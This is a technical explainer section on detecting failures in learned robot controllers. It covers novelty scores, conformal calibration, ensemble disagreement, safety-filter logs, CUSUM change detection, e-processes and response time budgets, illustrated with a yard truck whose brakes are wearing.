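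An accurate model also does not guarantee that the planner will use it well. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* compared planning methods in a navigation task with misleading routes. Planners that scored each plan with a single number reached at most 26.5 per cent, while planning through waypoints reached 78.8 to 92.7 per cent in a held-out version of the task. The paper concludes that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable.

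The residual also contains no information about whether the objective is right. If the truck's model has no variable for cargo, a broken pallet produces no prediction error. Adding cargo to the model would not solve this, because the reward would still count only deliveries. If the improved model predicts that fast cornering will break three pallets, and three break, the residual is zero.

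## Warnings from unfamiliar inputs, model disagreement and behaviour

A residual appears only after a prediction has gone wrong, so engineers also use warning signals that can come earlier or that don't require predicting the outcome. They check whether the inputs resemble the training data, whether several models agree, whether the controller behaves normally, and how often the safety filter intervenes. All four checks have exposed failures in tests, but the worn yard truck triggers none of them on day 100.

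### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty score measures how far a new input is from the controller's training data. One common method uses a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding, then measures how far that embedding is from those of images from known good runs. Another trains a second model to estimate how common such inputs were in training. Neither method needs examples of failure, which makes both attractive for machines that rarely fail. But both rely on the assumption that controllers fail on unfamiliar inputs.

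Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested that assumption on diffusion policies, learned controllers that generate actions by repeatedly removing noise from random numbers. It held fairly well in a simulated pushing task, because the policy failed in most of the states that were unlike the calibration runs. In another task, two simulated robots had to close boxes with sizes and proportions absent from training. The policy closed 41 per cent of them, but three novelty scores, each with a different image encoder, flagged every run, including the successes. On familiar boxes, the same scores had wrongly flagged only 2 to 5 per cent of the successes.

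The scores correctly identified the boxes as new but could not distinguish those the policy could handle from those it could not. An operator who stopped the robots at every alarm would have lost all the successful runs.

The world model can also cause the opposite mistake, in which an input looks familiar but leads to failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model had no training data from inside one forbidden region. For a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump out of it to a safe place. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a novelty score for that state alone would be low.

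In a related test, the training data contained no unsafe states. A safety filter that scored only the novelty of the state recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Scoring the state and action together raised this to 87 per cent, because the combination was unfamiliar even where the predicted result was familiar.

Novelty detection also has a limit that better encoders cannot remove. Engineers build the detector without examples of the inputs it must detect, so they partly guess where to put its boundary. If dangerous and safe cases produce the same inputs, no boundary can separate them, and the error bound that Wan and colleagues proved for indistinguishable states also applies.

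The yard truck is such a case, so its novelty scores on day 100 are as low as on day 1. A delivery of trailers in an unfamiliar colour would set off the alarm, although the colour has no effect on braking. The yard could instead give the detector pairs of brake commands and decelerations, since a 50 per cent command that yields only 2 m/s² was rare when the brakes were new. The detector would then work much like the residual that uses the brake command.

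### What conformal calibration guarantees

Whatever the score, someone has to choose the value that triggers the alarm. Many recent monitors use conformal calibration. Engineers collect $n$ successful runs, record the highest score in each and sort these maxima. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, they set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

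Suppose the yard has 19 successful runs and accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of runs. Then $k$ is 19, and the threshold is the highest score recorded. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is 1 in 20. This holds for any score, however complicated the network that produces it, but it requires enough runs. With only ten, even a threshold at the highest recorded score cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

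The calculation uses no failed runs, so it gives no bound on misses. For example, if a monitor ignores the truck and draws one random number per run, conformal calibration will still hold its false alarms to 5 per cent, but the monitor will detect only 5 per cent of the failures.

The guarantee also requires that new runs be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that only chance determines their order. Slow wear breaks this condition because later runs differ systematically from earlier ones. Recalibrating on recent runs restores the false-alarm rate but may cause more misses. Between day 46 and day 100, the truck drives too close to other vehicles, but every run ends without a collision as long as none of them stops suddenly. The yard would record those runs as successes and calibrate the monitor to accept them.

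### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models trained to make the same prediction, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to give similar answers where training data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are scarce, so a wide spread in their answers can indicate that the prediction is unreliable.

Seo and colleagues built this warning into a safety filter for robots that work from camera images. An ensemble predicts the world model's next latent from the current one and the proposed action. Each of the $K$ members returns a probability distribution $p_k$. The disagreement is

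$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the members predict the same wide range of outcomes, the average distribution equals each member's own and $D$ is zero. Ordinary randomness in the world therefore does not count as disagreement. $D$ grows when the members predict different things.

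The filter treats both collisions and steps with $D$ above a conformal threshold as failures. It then computes which situations make either kind of failure unavoidable and takes over before the robot reaches them. In the car test without unsafe training data, it detected 95 per cent of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold 0.3 above the calibrated value, the filter detected only 43 per cent.

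They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, 41 per cent of 1,000 runs failed. A filter based only on the failures in its training data reduced this to 30 per cent, and adding disagreement reduced it to 20 per cent. On a real arm, they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with the disagreement filter than with the simpler one.

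Disagreement measures only part of the error. For predictions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with average $\bar f$ and a true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-\bar f)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which a monitor can compute without knowing $y$. The middle term is the error they share, which comparing the members cannot reveal.

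Suppose the truck has five braking models, all trained on logs from its first month. For a full-force stop they predict decelerations of 4.97, 4.99, 5.01, 5.01 and 5.02 m/s², with a standard deviation of about 0.02 m/s² (all the truck's numbers are illustrative). On day 100 the brakes deliver 4 m/s², so every model is wrong by about 1 m/s², fifty times the spread. More models of the same kind would also predict about 5 m/s², so adding them would not reveal the error. A shared error also kept the ensemble from giving a warning in Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test.

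Seo and colleagues train their ensemble on the same stored data as the world model, and they warn that a prediction can be wrong even when it looks familiar from that data. They also assume that no unknown disturbance appears while the filter is operating.

The yard could make disagreement more informative by training the ensemble's members on different periods. Given a 50 per cent brake command, a model trained on the first month would predict a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², and one trained on the latest month about 2.1. The spread would then reflect a change in the truck as well as a shortage of data. But the yard would have to keep the old model in the ensemble, and the logs would have to contain the brake command.

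### Erratic actions and stalled progress

Some monitors check the controller's behaviour for signs of trouble. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which combines a fast test for erratic actions with a slow test for lack of progress.

The fast test uses the way many robot policies plan. At each decision, the policy generates a sequence of future actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. A single pair of plans may differ for harmless reasons, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may sample left once and right the next time. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the two batches over the overlapping steps. It adds up these distances during the run:

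$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat D(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_{i+1}).$$

An alarm sounds when $\eta_t$ passes a threshold based on successful runs. Because $\eta_t$ is a sum, it can reveal a policy that is slightly inconsistent throughout, even if no single step stands out. In the box-closing task, this test detected 99 per cent of the failures and raised no alarm on 94 per cent of the successes. Unlike the novelty scores, it accepted most of the successes with unfamiliar boxes.

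A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. For these cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the robot is still on course. The model receives video of the run, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. One such model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for detecting a stalled robot but far too slow to prevent a collision.

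Agia tested both parts on failures in which the robot mostly stalled or drifted. The fast test detected only 44 per cent of them. With the video model added, Sentinel detected 93 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and this test had only ten calibration runs. Agia offers no guarantee on misses; such a guarantee would require failed runs for calibration.

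The yard truck drives smoothly. Its planner has a precise but outdated figure for the brakes, so each new plan matches the last. The trailers also reach their docks on time, so neither test flags a problem.

### Failure patterns inside the controller

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a general robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on tasks like those in their training, but only 30 to 60 per cent of the time on new tasks. The internal features of failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed, so the monitor's designers trained a small network to turn these features into a failure score. They trained it on both successful and failed runs with one label per run, so nobody had to mark the moment when a run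 went wrong.

The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each decision. Across four simulated benchmarks, its better version averaged an AUROC of 78.0 per cent on tasks absent from its training, compared with 73.9 per cent for the best alternative. Measures of the controller's confidence in its outputs did much worse, averaging between 54 and 62 per cent on the two benchmarks where they applied.

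*SAFE* uses a conformal threshold that varies over the course of a run. It calibrates the threshold on successful runs of familiar tasks and tests it on new tasks. Runs of the new tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the formal limit on false alarms does not cover them, and only the test results show how the monitor performs on them.

A monitor of this kind also depends on a particular version of the controller. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that an update to a policy or its encoder can change both the situations the robot meets and the features the detector reads. The detector then needs recalibrating with data from the updated system.

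In routine driving, the truck produces the same readings with worn brakes as with new ones, so the internal features and failure score are the same too. The yard also has no data from crashes with worn brakes to train the monitor on.

### Checking whether actions have their expected effect

Many robot policies send out a long sequence of actions without using new observations until it ends. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a monitor for this interval, which lasted 50 actions, or five seconds, in its simulated kitchen robot. If a cup slips from the gripper in the first second, the arm may still go through the motion of placing it on the shelf.

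A separate world model, frozen after training, predicts how the camera's view should change if the committed actions work. At each new image, the monitor measures the gap between the predicted and actual image features and starts a new prediction. A small network combines recent gaps into a risk score, because a single gap may come from a shadow or a brief contact. When the score crosses a conformal threshold, the policy replans the remaining actions.

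The researchers measured timely recall, the share of disrupted runs in which the alarm came after the disturbance but early enough for a repair to help. They set every detector's target to one false intervention in 20 successful runs:

| Detector | Timely recall |
|---|---|
| World model with the actions | 77.9% |
| Best detector based on the policy's own signals | 68.6% |
| World model without the actions | 48.6% |
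| World model trained with actions and outcomes mismatched | 37.9% |

All four had almost the same false-alarm rate, but the best caught twice as many failures in time as the worst. The drop from the first row to the third also shows that information about the action helps, since a cup that stays on the table looks normal unless the arm was supposed to lift it.

Timely recall fell to 70.4 per cent for 186 failures that arose without deliberate disturbance. It was also lower for light disturbances (71.2 per cent) than for heavy ones (82.0 per cent). A repair could still save about 90 per cent of the runs with light disturbances but only 42 per cent of those with heavy ones, so the monitor performed worse on the runs where an early warning would have been more useful. Every deliberate disturbance was a sudden event, such as a push or a displaced object, so the tests provide no evidence about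 gradual wear.

The calibration weakened when conditions changed. False interventions occurred in 4.8 per cent of ordinary successful runs, but in 6.1 per cent with slight camera shake and 7.4 per cent when something briefly blocked the view. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention under the calibrated conditions. It does not cover missed failures or what happens after a repair.

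One advantage of a frozen model for the yard truck is that its predictions do not change as the brakes wear. But like a residual, it can reveal the wear in routine stops only if it treats the brake command, rather than the requested deceleration, as the action.

### How often the safety filter intervenes

A safety filter's log is itself a warning signal, because it records how often the filter overrode the controller and how much margin it calculated each time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends also recording near misses and runs that succeeded unsafely. These records are very easy to collect but hard to interpret.

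The block-pulling experiment by Seo and colleagues shows that interventions and safety can be only loosely connected. They ran the same controller with different filters. Two of the filters, CQL and COMBO, used standard training methods that discourage unfamiliar actions without measuring model disagreement.

| Filter | Interventions | Failed runs | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% |
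| CQL | 2.3% | 33% | 4% |
| Known failures only | 7.2% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 37.7% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 50.9% | 18% | 28% |
| COMBO | 54.8% | 41% | 12% |

The filter that intervened most often did not reduce failures overall, while one that intervened much less often halved them. Intervention rate alone therefore cannot show whether a filter reduces failures.

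Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the truck makes 1,000 close approaches a day, and the number the filter rejects falls from 40 in the first month to 4 in the third. The controller may have learned to keep its distance, or to stay a few centimetres inside the filter's limit. The yard may have had less traffic at its busiest junction, or an engineer may have relaxed the limit after complaints about needless braking. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

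An outdated model can also keep the count low. On day 100 the truck's filter still accepts every 11-metre gap and logs a margin of 1 metre, although the true margin is −1.5 metres. If the yard recalculated the logged margins with the deceleration from a recent full-force brake test, it would see the decline within weeks.

A good filter that intervenes often can make a bad controller look safe. Suppose one truck proposes 200 dangerous approaches a day and another proposes 2, and the filter wrongly accepts one dangerous proposal in a thousand. If its errors are independent, the first truck makes a dangerous approach about every five days and the second about every 500. Most such approaches end harmlessly, so both trucks may go a year without a collision. Someone who saw only the collision record might conclude that the first truck's controller no longer needed its filter.

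Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that logs keep proposed actions separate from executed ones. If the retraining data omit the interventions, a success that depended on the filter looks like evidence that the controller is safe by itself. The yard should also divide the number of interventions by the number of close approaches, since a busy week produces more of both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that even a long record without accidents may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

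### When every signal is quiet

Engineers often combine several signals so that one may catch what another misses. Sentinel shows that this can work when the signals respond to different failures. Combining signals also produces more false alarms. If each of four monitors raises a false alarm on at most 5 per cent of healthy runs, together they may do so on as many as 20 per cent.

Liu and colleagues sorted undisturbed runs by the policy's own uncertainty and the world model's risk score. Both signals were low in 52 per cent of the runs, and 12 per cent of those runs failed, compared with about 25 per cent of all runs. The runs with two low signals still accounted for a quarter of all failures. Low policy uncertainty alone would have been much less reassuring, because nearly three-quarters of the failures occurred while it was low.

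The absence of warnings is evidence against a failure only to the extent that the failure would have made warnings more likely. Suppose one truck in ten at the yard has badly worn brakes, and that in routine driving, trucks with worn and new brakes produce equally familiar inputs, equal agreement among the models, equally smooth driving and equally few interventions. A day without warnings is then equally likely with either kind of brakes, so even after a year without warnings, the chance that a given truck has worn brakes is still one in ten. The full-force test described earlier, which misses 2.3 per cent of trucks with worn brakes and wrongly stops 2.3 per cent of those with new ones, would reduce that chance to about 1 in 380 for a truck that passes.

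## How long a slow failure goes unnoticed, and whether time remains to act

A full-force brake test shows within seconds whether a truck's brakes have worn, but it interrupts the truck's work. A monitor that relies on ordinary stops has to add up weak evidence from many stops, and the brakes keep wearing in the meantime. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. The aim is to raise the alarm as soon as possible after a change while limiting false alarms before it.

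### The CUSUM rule

The simplest detector, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a limit and ignores all earlier ones. A small shift rarely pushes a single reading over the limit, so the chart is slow to reveal it. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps the earlier evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. For each observation $x_n$ the rule calculates the log-likelihood ratio

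$$\ell(x_n) = \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)},$$

where $f_0$ is the probability density of readings from a healthy system and $f_1$ the density after the change. A positive value is evidence of a change. The rule adds it to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

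Suppose the change raises the average of normally distributed readings by 0.1 standard deviations. A reading one standard deviation above the healthy average then adds 0.095 to the total, and a reading exactly at the healthy average subtracts 0.005. In a healthy system the total tends to fall, but the reset keeps it near zero, so a long healthy period does not build up a deficit that later evidence would first have to cancel. After the change, the total rises by 0.005 per observation on average.

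Xie and colleagues simulated this shift, starting at observation 500. It is invisible in a plot of the readings. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations after it began, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average delay for a threshold of 2 at about 250 observations, with a false alarm about every 1,000.

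### A limit on speed

In 1971 Lorden showed how fast any detector can be. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of observations between false alarms, and let $D$ be the average evidence that one observation supplies after the change, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}.$$

Keeping false alarms this rare requires about $\log\gamma$ units of evidence before the alarm, and each observation supplies $D$. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become rarer. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) recounts a stronger result, proved in 1986, that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at any given false alarm rate. Shiryaev-Roberts is better when the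 change comes after a long series of false alarms, but the two procedures differ significantly only for small changes.

The evidence per observation varies enormously between applications. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that each token, or word fragment, of a language model's output supplies 3.5 units of evidence once the model starts to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is 1.3 tokens. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations supplies only $\delta^2/2$ units per observation, or 0.005 for a shift of 0.1. With one false alarm per 100,000 observations, the formula gives

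$$\frac{\log 100{,}000}{0.005} = \frac{11.5}{0.005} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ observations}.$$

This figure is a first approximation. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more accurate expression that subtracts a constant from $\log\gamma$, and the constant is large for such a small shift. A threshold of 11.5 guarantees a false alarm rate well below the target of one per 100,000 observations. Tuning the threshold to meet that target exactly lowers it to about 6.2, which gives an average delay of about 1,050 observations.

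### When the shift keeps growing

Wear starts at zero and grows, so early observations provide almost no evidence of it and later ones provide much more. Liang and colleagues extended Lorden's limit to such gradual changes. The detection delay is about the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach $\log\gamma$.

For a steady drift of $c$ standard deviations per observation, the $i$-th observation after the onset has an average shift of $ci$ and supplies $(ci)^2/2$ units of evidence. After $n$ observations the total is

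$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c^2 i^2}{2} \approx \frac{c^2 n^3}{6}.$$

Setting this equal to $\log\gamma$ gives the delay:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\log\gamma}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) derived the same cube root for machines with several sensors, and it closely matched their simulations. The sum of the squared drift rates replaces $c^2$, so eight equally affected sensors with independent noise halve the delay compared with one.

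The estimate assumes independent, normally distributed noise of known size, a known healthy average, and a known, constant drift rate. It also uses the first-order approximation, although the error is reduced because the delay depends on the cube root of the required evidence. Halving the required evidence, for example, shortens the delay by only about a fifth.

### The truck's brakes

Suppose the yard truck makes 20 stops a day and its brakes lose 0.0005 m/s² of deceleration at each one, or 0.01 m/s² a day (all the truck's numbers are illustrative). The 1-metre buffer covers a loss of 0.45 m/s², so it is used up after about 910 stops.

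Each informative stop gives an estimate of the full-force deceleration with an error of 0.5 m/s². The drift is then 0.001 standard deviations per stop. With one false alarm per 100,000 measurements, the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{6 \times 11.5}{0.001^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 410 \text{ stops}.$$

But many stops are too gentle to reveal anything about the brakes. If only one stop in ten is informative, evidence accumulates at a tenth of the rate and the delay becomes 2.15 times as long (the cube root of ten).

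| Informative stops | Average alarm | Deceleration lost by then | Stops left before the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stop 410 | 0.21 m/s² | 500 |
| One in ten | Stop 880 | 0.44 m/s² | 30 |
| One in twenty | Stop 1,100 | 0.56 m/s² | None (200 too late) |

Tuning the threshold would make all three alarms sound earlier. If tuning halved the required evidence, the last alarm would sound at about stop 880, just in time.

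These figures are also averages. The monitor needs 11.5 units of evidence to raise an alarm. With one informative stop in ten, it has collected an average of 12.5 by stop 910, but random noise gives that total a standard deviation of 5, so the alarm would come too late for roughly four trucks in ten.

If every stop is informative, a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 stops means one in about 20 years for a single truck, but one every 50 working days for a fleet of a hundred. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would delay detection of the slow failure only from stop 410 to stop 460.

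Slow wear is also easier to catch in time than fast wear. If the brakes wore ten times faster, the alarm would come after 88 stops, only three before the margin was gone, even if every stop were informative. A slow failure leaves time for many measurements, but these help only if they contain information about the brakes.

### Correlated noise, seasons and an unknown onset

Errors in successive measurements often resemble each other, for example because the truck pulls similar loads all morning. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further stop, each measurement is worth only a third of an independent one for detecting slow drift. The alarm then comes at about stop 590 instead of stop 410. With a correlation of 0.9, it comes at about stop 1,100.

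Ignoring the correlation is worse, because the monitor then counts a run of similar errors as independent evidence. In the example with a sudden shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a CUSUM tuned for one false alarm per 100,000 observations would raise one about every 3,000 observations if the correlation were 0.5.

Occasional extreme or corrupted readings also make detection harder. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) studies a detector for such data. In its theory, shifts below a certain size cannot be detected. Just above that size, the delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

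Seasonal change can look exactly like wear. If autumn rain lowers the measured deceleration by 0.3 m/s² over 30 working days, it falls by 0.01 m/s² a day, the same rate as from wear. A monitor without a weather model would raise a false alarm on a truck with sound brakes. If the yard set the monitor to tolerate a fall of 0.3 m/s², wear would start to count as evidence only at stop 600, and the alarm would come around stop 1,010, too late even if every stop were informative.

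Comparing the truck with another that has new brakes and works in the same weather would remove the seasonal effect. The difference between two measurements has twice the variance of one, so the alarm would come at about stop 520. The yard could also test several explanations at once, such as wear, rain and a heavier load. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a near-optimal test that stops when the evidence for one explanation exceeds the evidence for each of the others by a preset amount. The test still requires the explanations to predict different measurements.

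The onset of a failure is often unknown too. CUSUM can handle an unknown onset with a single running total when the shift is sudden, but Liang and colleagues show that this method fails for growing changes. A new reading can make an earlier onset the most likely one, so the monitor has to keep and reconsider past readings. It can limit the computation by searching only a window of recent observations, but the window must be longer than the expected delay, which for the truck means more than 410 stops.

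Cao, Xie and Gebraeel warn against subtracting each measurement from the next to turn a steady drift into a constant shift, because this differencing doubles the noise variance. In simulated data on aircraft-engine wear, it almost erased a trend that was clear in the original signal. After differencing, the truck's monitor would have to detect a shift of 0.0005 m/s² in noise of 0.7 m/s².

A detector designed for sudden changes can also misjudge how a failure is developing. In an example in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two such detectors were slow to detect the onset of a gradual transition and reported it as a single change near its midpoint. For the truck at stop 410, a similar detector might report a loss of 0.15 m/s² that began at stop 205 and has not grown since. An engineer who believed this report would see no need to hurry, although the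 true loss is already 0.21 m/s² and increasing.

Methods that look for a change of slope avoid this mistake. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applies one to daily infection counts early in a pandemic. The method detected an increase in slope on 26 February and estimated that the change had occurred about five days earlier. The paper cautions that such an early alarm may rest on few observations, in which case the calculated false alarm rate may be too low.

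### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but if it runs long enough on a healthy system, it will eventually raise one. An e-process instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler's capital in a game that is fair, or unfavourable to the gambler, as long as the system is healthy. The capital $M_t$ starts at 1 and can never become negative. Before each observation the monitor places a bet, and afterwards it multiplies the capital by the result. Ville's inequality then states that, in a healthy system,

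$$P\left(\sup_{t} M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20. The probability that this ever happens in a healthy system is at most 5 per cent, however often someone checks the capital and whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary confidence level for a single calculation does not hold under repeated checking.

However, a long healthy period can use up the monitor's capital. For the shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a monitor that bets on the shift from the start needs about 600 observations for its capital to reach 20 if the shift is already present. If the shift begins after 1,000 healthy observations, the monitor must first recover its losses, and the delay grows to about 1,600 observations. Bets that adapt to recent observations can reduce these losses.

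### A monitor for learned barrier certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process to check a safety argument while the system runs. The certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. $B$ is high near danger, unlike the barrier function $h$ of a safety filter. If the expected value of $B$ never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of $B$. A starting value of 0.1, for example, would limit that probability to 10 per cent.

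When a neural network has learned $B$ from data, the condition may be false from the outset, or it may become false when the system changes. The monitor bets against it. At each step it multiplies its capital by

$$1 + \lambda_t\bigl(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\bigr),$$

where it chooses the stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ before the next state is known. If $B$ rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the stake is 4, the capital grows by 20 per cent. Limiting the stake to $1/B(x_t)$ prevents the capital from becoming negative. The monitor raises its stake when $B$ has recently been rising and stops betting when it has been falling.

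The method needs the state to calculate $B$, but it needs no model of the system's motion and no calibration runs. Its guarantee limits false alarms within one run but does not limit missed failures. An alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm. In one simulated system with added noise, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm although none left the safe set.

In tests on a system with a valid certificate, the false alarm rate at the standard 5 per cent threshold was at most 0.9 per cent from any of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from about 80 per cent of starting states. Without intervention, 43 per cent of runs in one of these systems left the safe set. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, even with a threshold that required extra evidence early in the run.

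The researchers also tested a general robot controller on three tasks, such as opening a drawer. They injected six faults, among them rotated movement commands and a constant force on the hand, and counted how often the arm left its workspace in 180 runs:

| Response and threshold | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|
| No stop | 83 |
| Stop at the alarm, extra evidence required early | 65 |
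| Stop at the alarm, standard threshold | 40 |
| Stop at the alarm, less evidence required early | 19 |

The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs during the test. But the threshold with the best result raises the guaranteed limit on the probability of a false alarm from 10 to 27 per cent per run. Stopping the robot did not help it complete its task, which it did in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it. Correcting the controller's commands with data from the runs raised the completion rate to 56 per cent.

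The monitor resets its capital to 1 at the start of every run, so weak evidence of slow wear would never accumulate across runs. Carrying capital from one run to the next is possible in principle, but the researchers leave it for future work. Repeated runs also make a false alarm more likely. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5 per cent, the monitor could allow 0.05 per cent for each run, but its capital would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm.

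### Calibration when conditions change by a limited amount

Ordinary conformal calibration sets a threshold from successful runs and requires new runs to come from the same conditions. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement. It assumes that the statistical distance between the distributions of runs in calibration and in service is at most a known amount $\epsilon$.

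Zhao and colleagues' monitor predicts the rest of a run and calculates the margin by which the predicted run would satisfy a safety rule. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error, which is based on calibration data and increases with $\epsilon$. If the result is positive, the run will satisfy the rule with at least the chosen probability. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm and also used a simple F-16 example, in which altitude noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet during calibration and 3.5 feet in service.

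When $\epsilon$ is a total-variation distance and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, the threshold becomes the calibration score at the level

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)(1-\delta+\epsilon),$$

where $K$ is the number of calibration runs. This level cannot exceed 1. With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent and no shift, 19 runs are enough. A shift of 0.03 requires 49 runs, and a shift of 0.04 requires 99. At 0.05 or more, no finite number of runs gives a useful threshold.

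The method suits changes with a natural limit, such as the difference between a simulator and a laboratory, but wear has no such limit. For a single brake measurement with an error of 0.5 m/s², the distance passes 0.03 when the brakes have lost just under 0.04 m/s², which happens within four days. The yard would have to keep raising $\epsilon$, and it would have to measure the wear by other means to know by how much.

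Other methods adjust the threshold during operation to keep the error rate near its target, without a fixed bound on the shift. Cao, Wu and colleagues point out that the guarantees of such conformal monitors hold only on average or in the long run, so they do not control false alarms at every possible stopping time.

### The time budget

An alarm before the margin is gone can still come too late, because the response takes time as well. Safety requires

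$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{recover}} \le T_{\text{margin}},$$

where $T_{\text{margin}}$ runs from the start of the failure to the last moment at which harm is still avoidable.

For brake wear, the time left to act is measured in days. If the workshop needs five working days to fit new pads, the truck makes 100 stops in that time, so the alarm must come by stop 810. An alarm at stop 880 leaves only a day and a half. The yard could immediately lengthen the truck's gap from 11 to 12 metres while it waits for the pads, which restores nearly all of the buffer. The deadline for the alarm therefore depends on which responses are ready.

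In an emergency, there is only a fraction of a second to act. Suppose the sensors and network take 0.05 seconds, the decision 0.1, the switch to the fallback controller 0.05 and the build-up of brake pressure 0.2. At 10 m/s, the truck travels 4 metres in those 0.4 seconds, four times its buffer, before it brakes at full force.

An uncertain sensor delay can also make a verdict impossible. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, by Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, gives the example of an event that must occur within 10 milliseconds. The monitor receives the report after 15 milliseconds, and the delay could be anything from 0 to 10 milliseconds. The event may have been on time or late, and the monitor cannot determine which from any later observation.

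Sometimes a second event resolves the uncertainty. Suppose a rule requires event $a$ within 10 milliseconds and forbids event $b$ before 20 milliseconds. The report of $a$ arrives at 17.3 milliseconds and the report of $b$ at 27.1. Event $a$ was on time only if its report took at least 7.3 milliseconds, and $b$ was late enough only if its report took at most 7.1. If delays vary by less than 0.2 milliseconds, they cannot both be true, so the system has broken the rule.

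Some failures happen too quickly for any statistical test to catch. In the robot experiments of Cao, Wu and colleagues, one arm left its workspace at step 206 without intervention, and the alarm at step 154 came early enough to stop it. In other runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. A simple limit on the arm's distance from the edge would not have to wait for evidence, but it would have to leave the arm enough room to stop.

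The response must also work on the changed system. The robot's protective stop set the motion command to zero and locked the joints, which works even when a fault has rotated every movement command by 180 degrees. A fallback that tried to steer the arm back to the centre would have sent its commands through the same fault and pushed the arm outwards.

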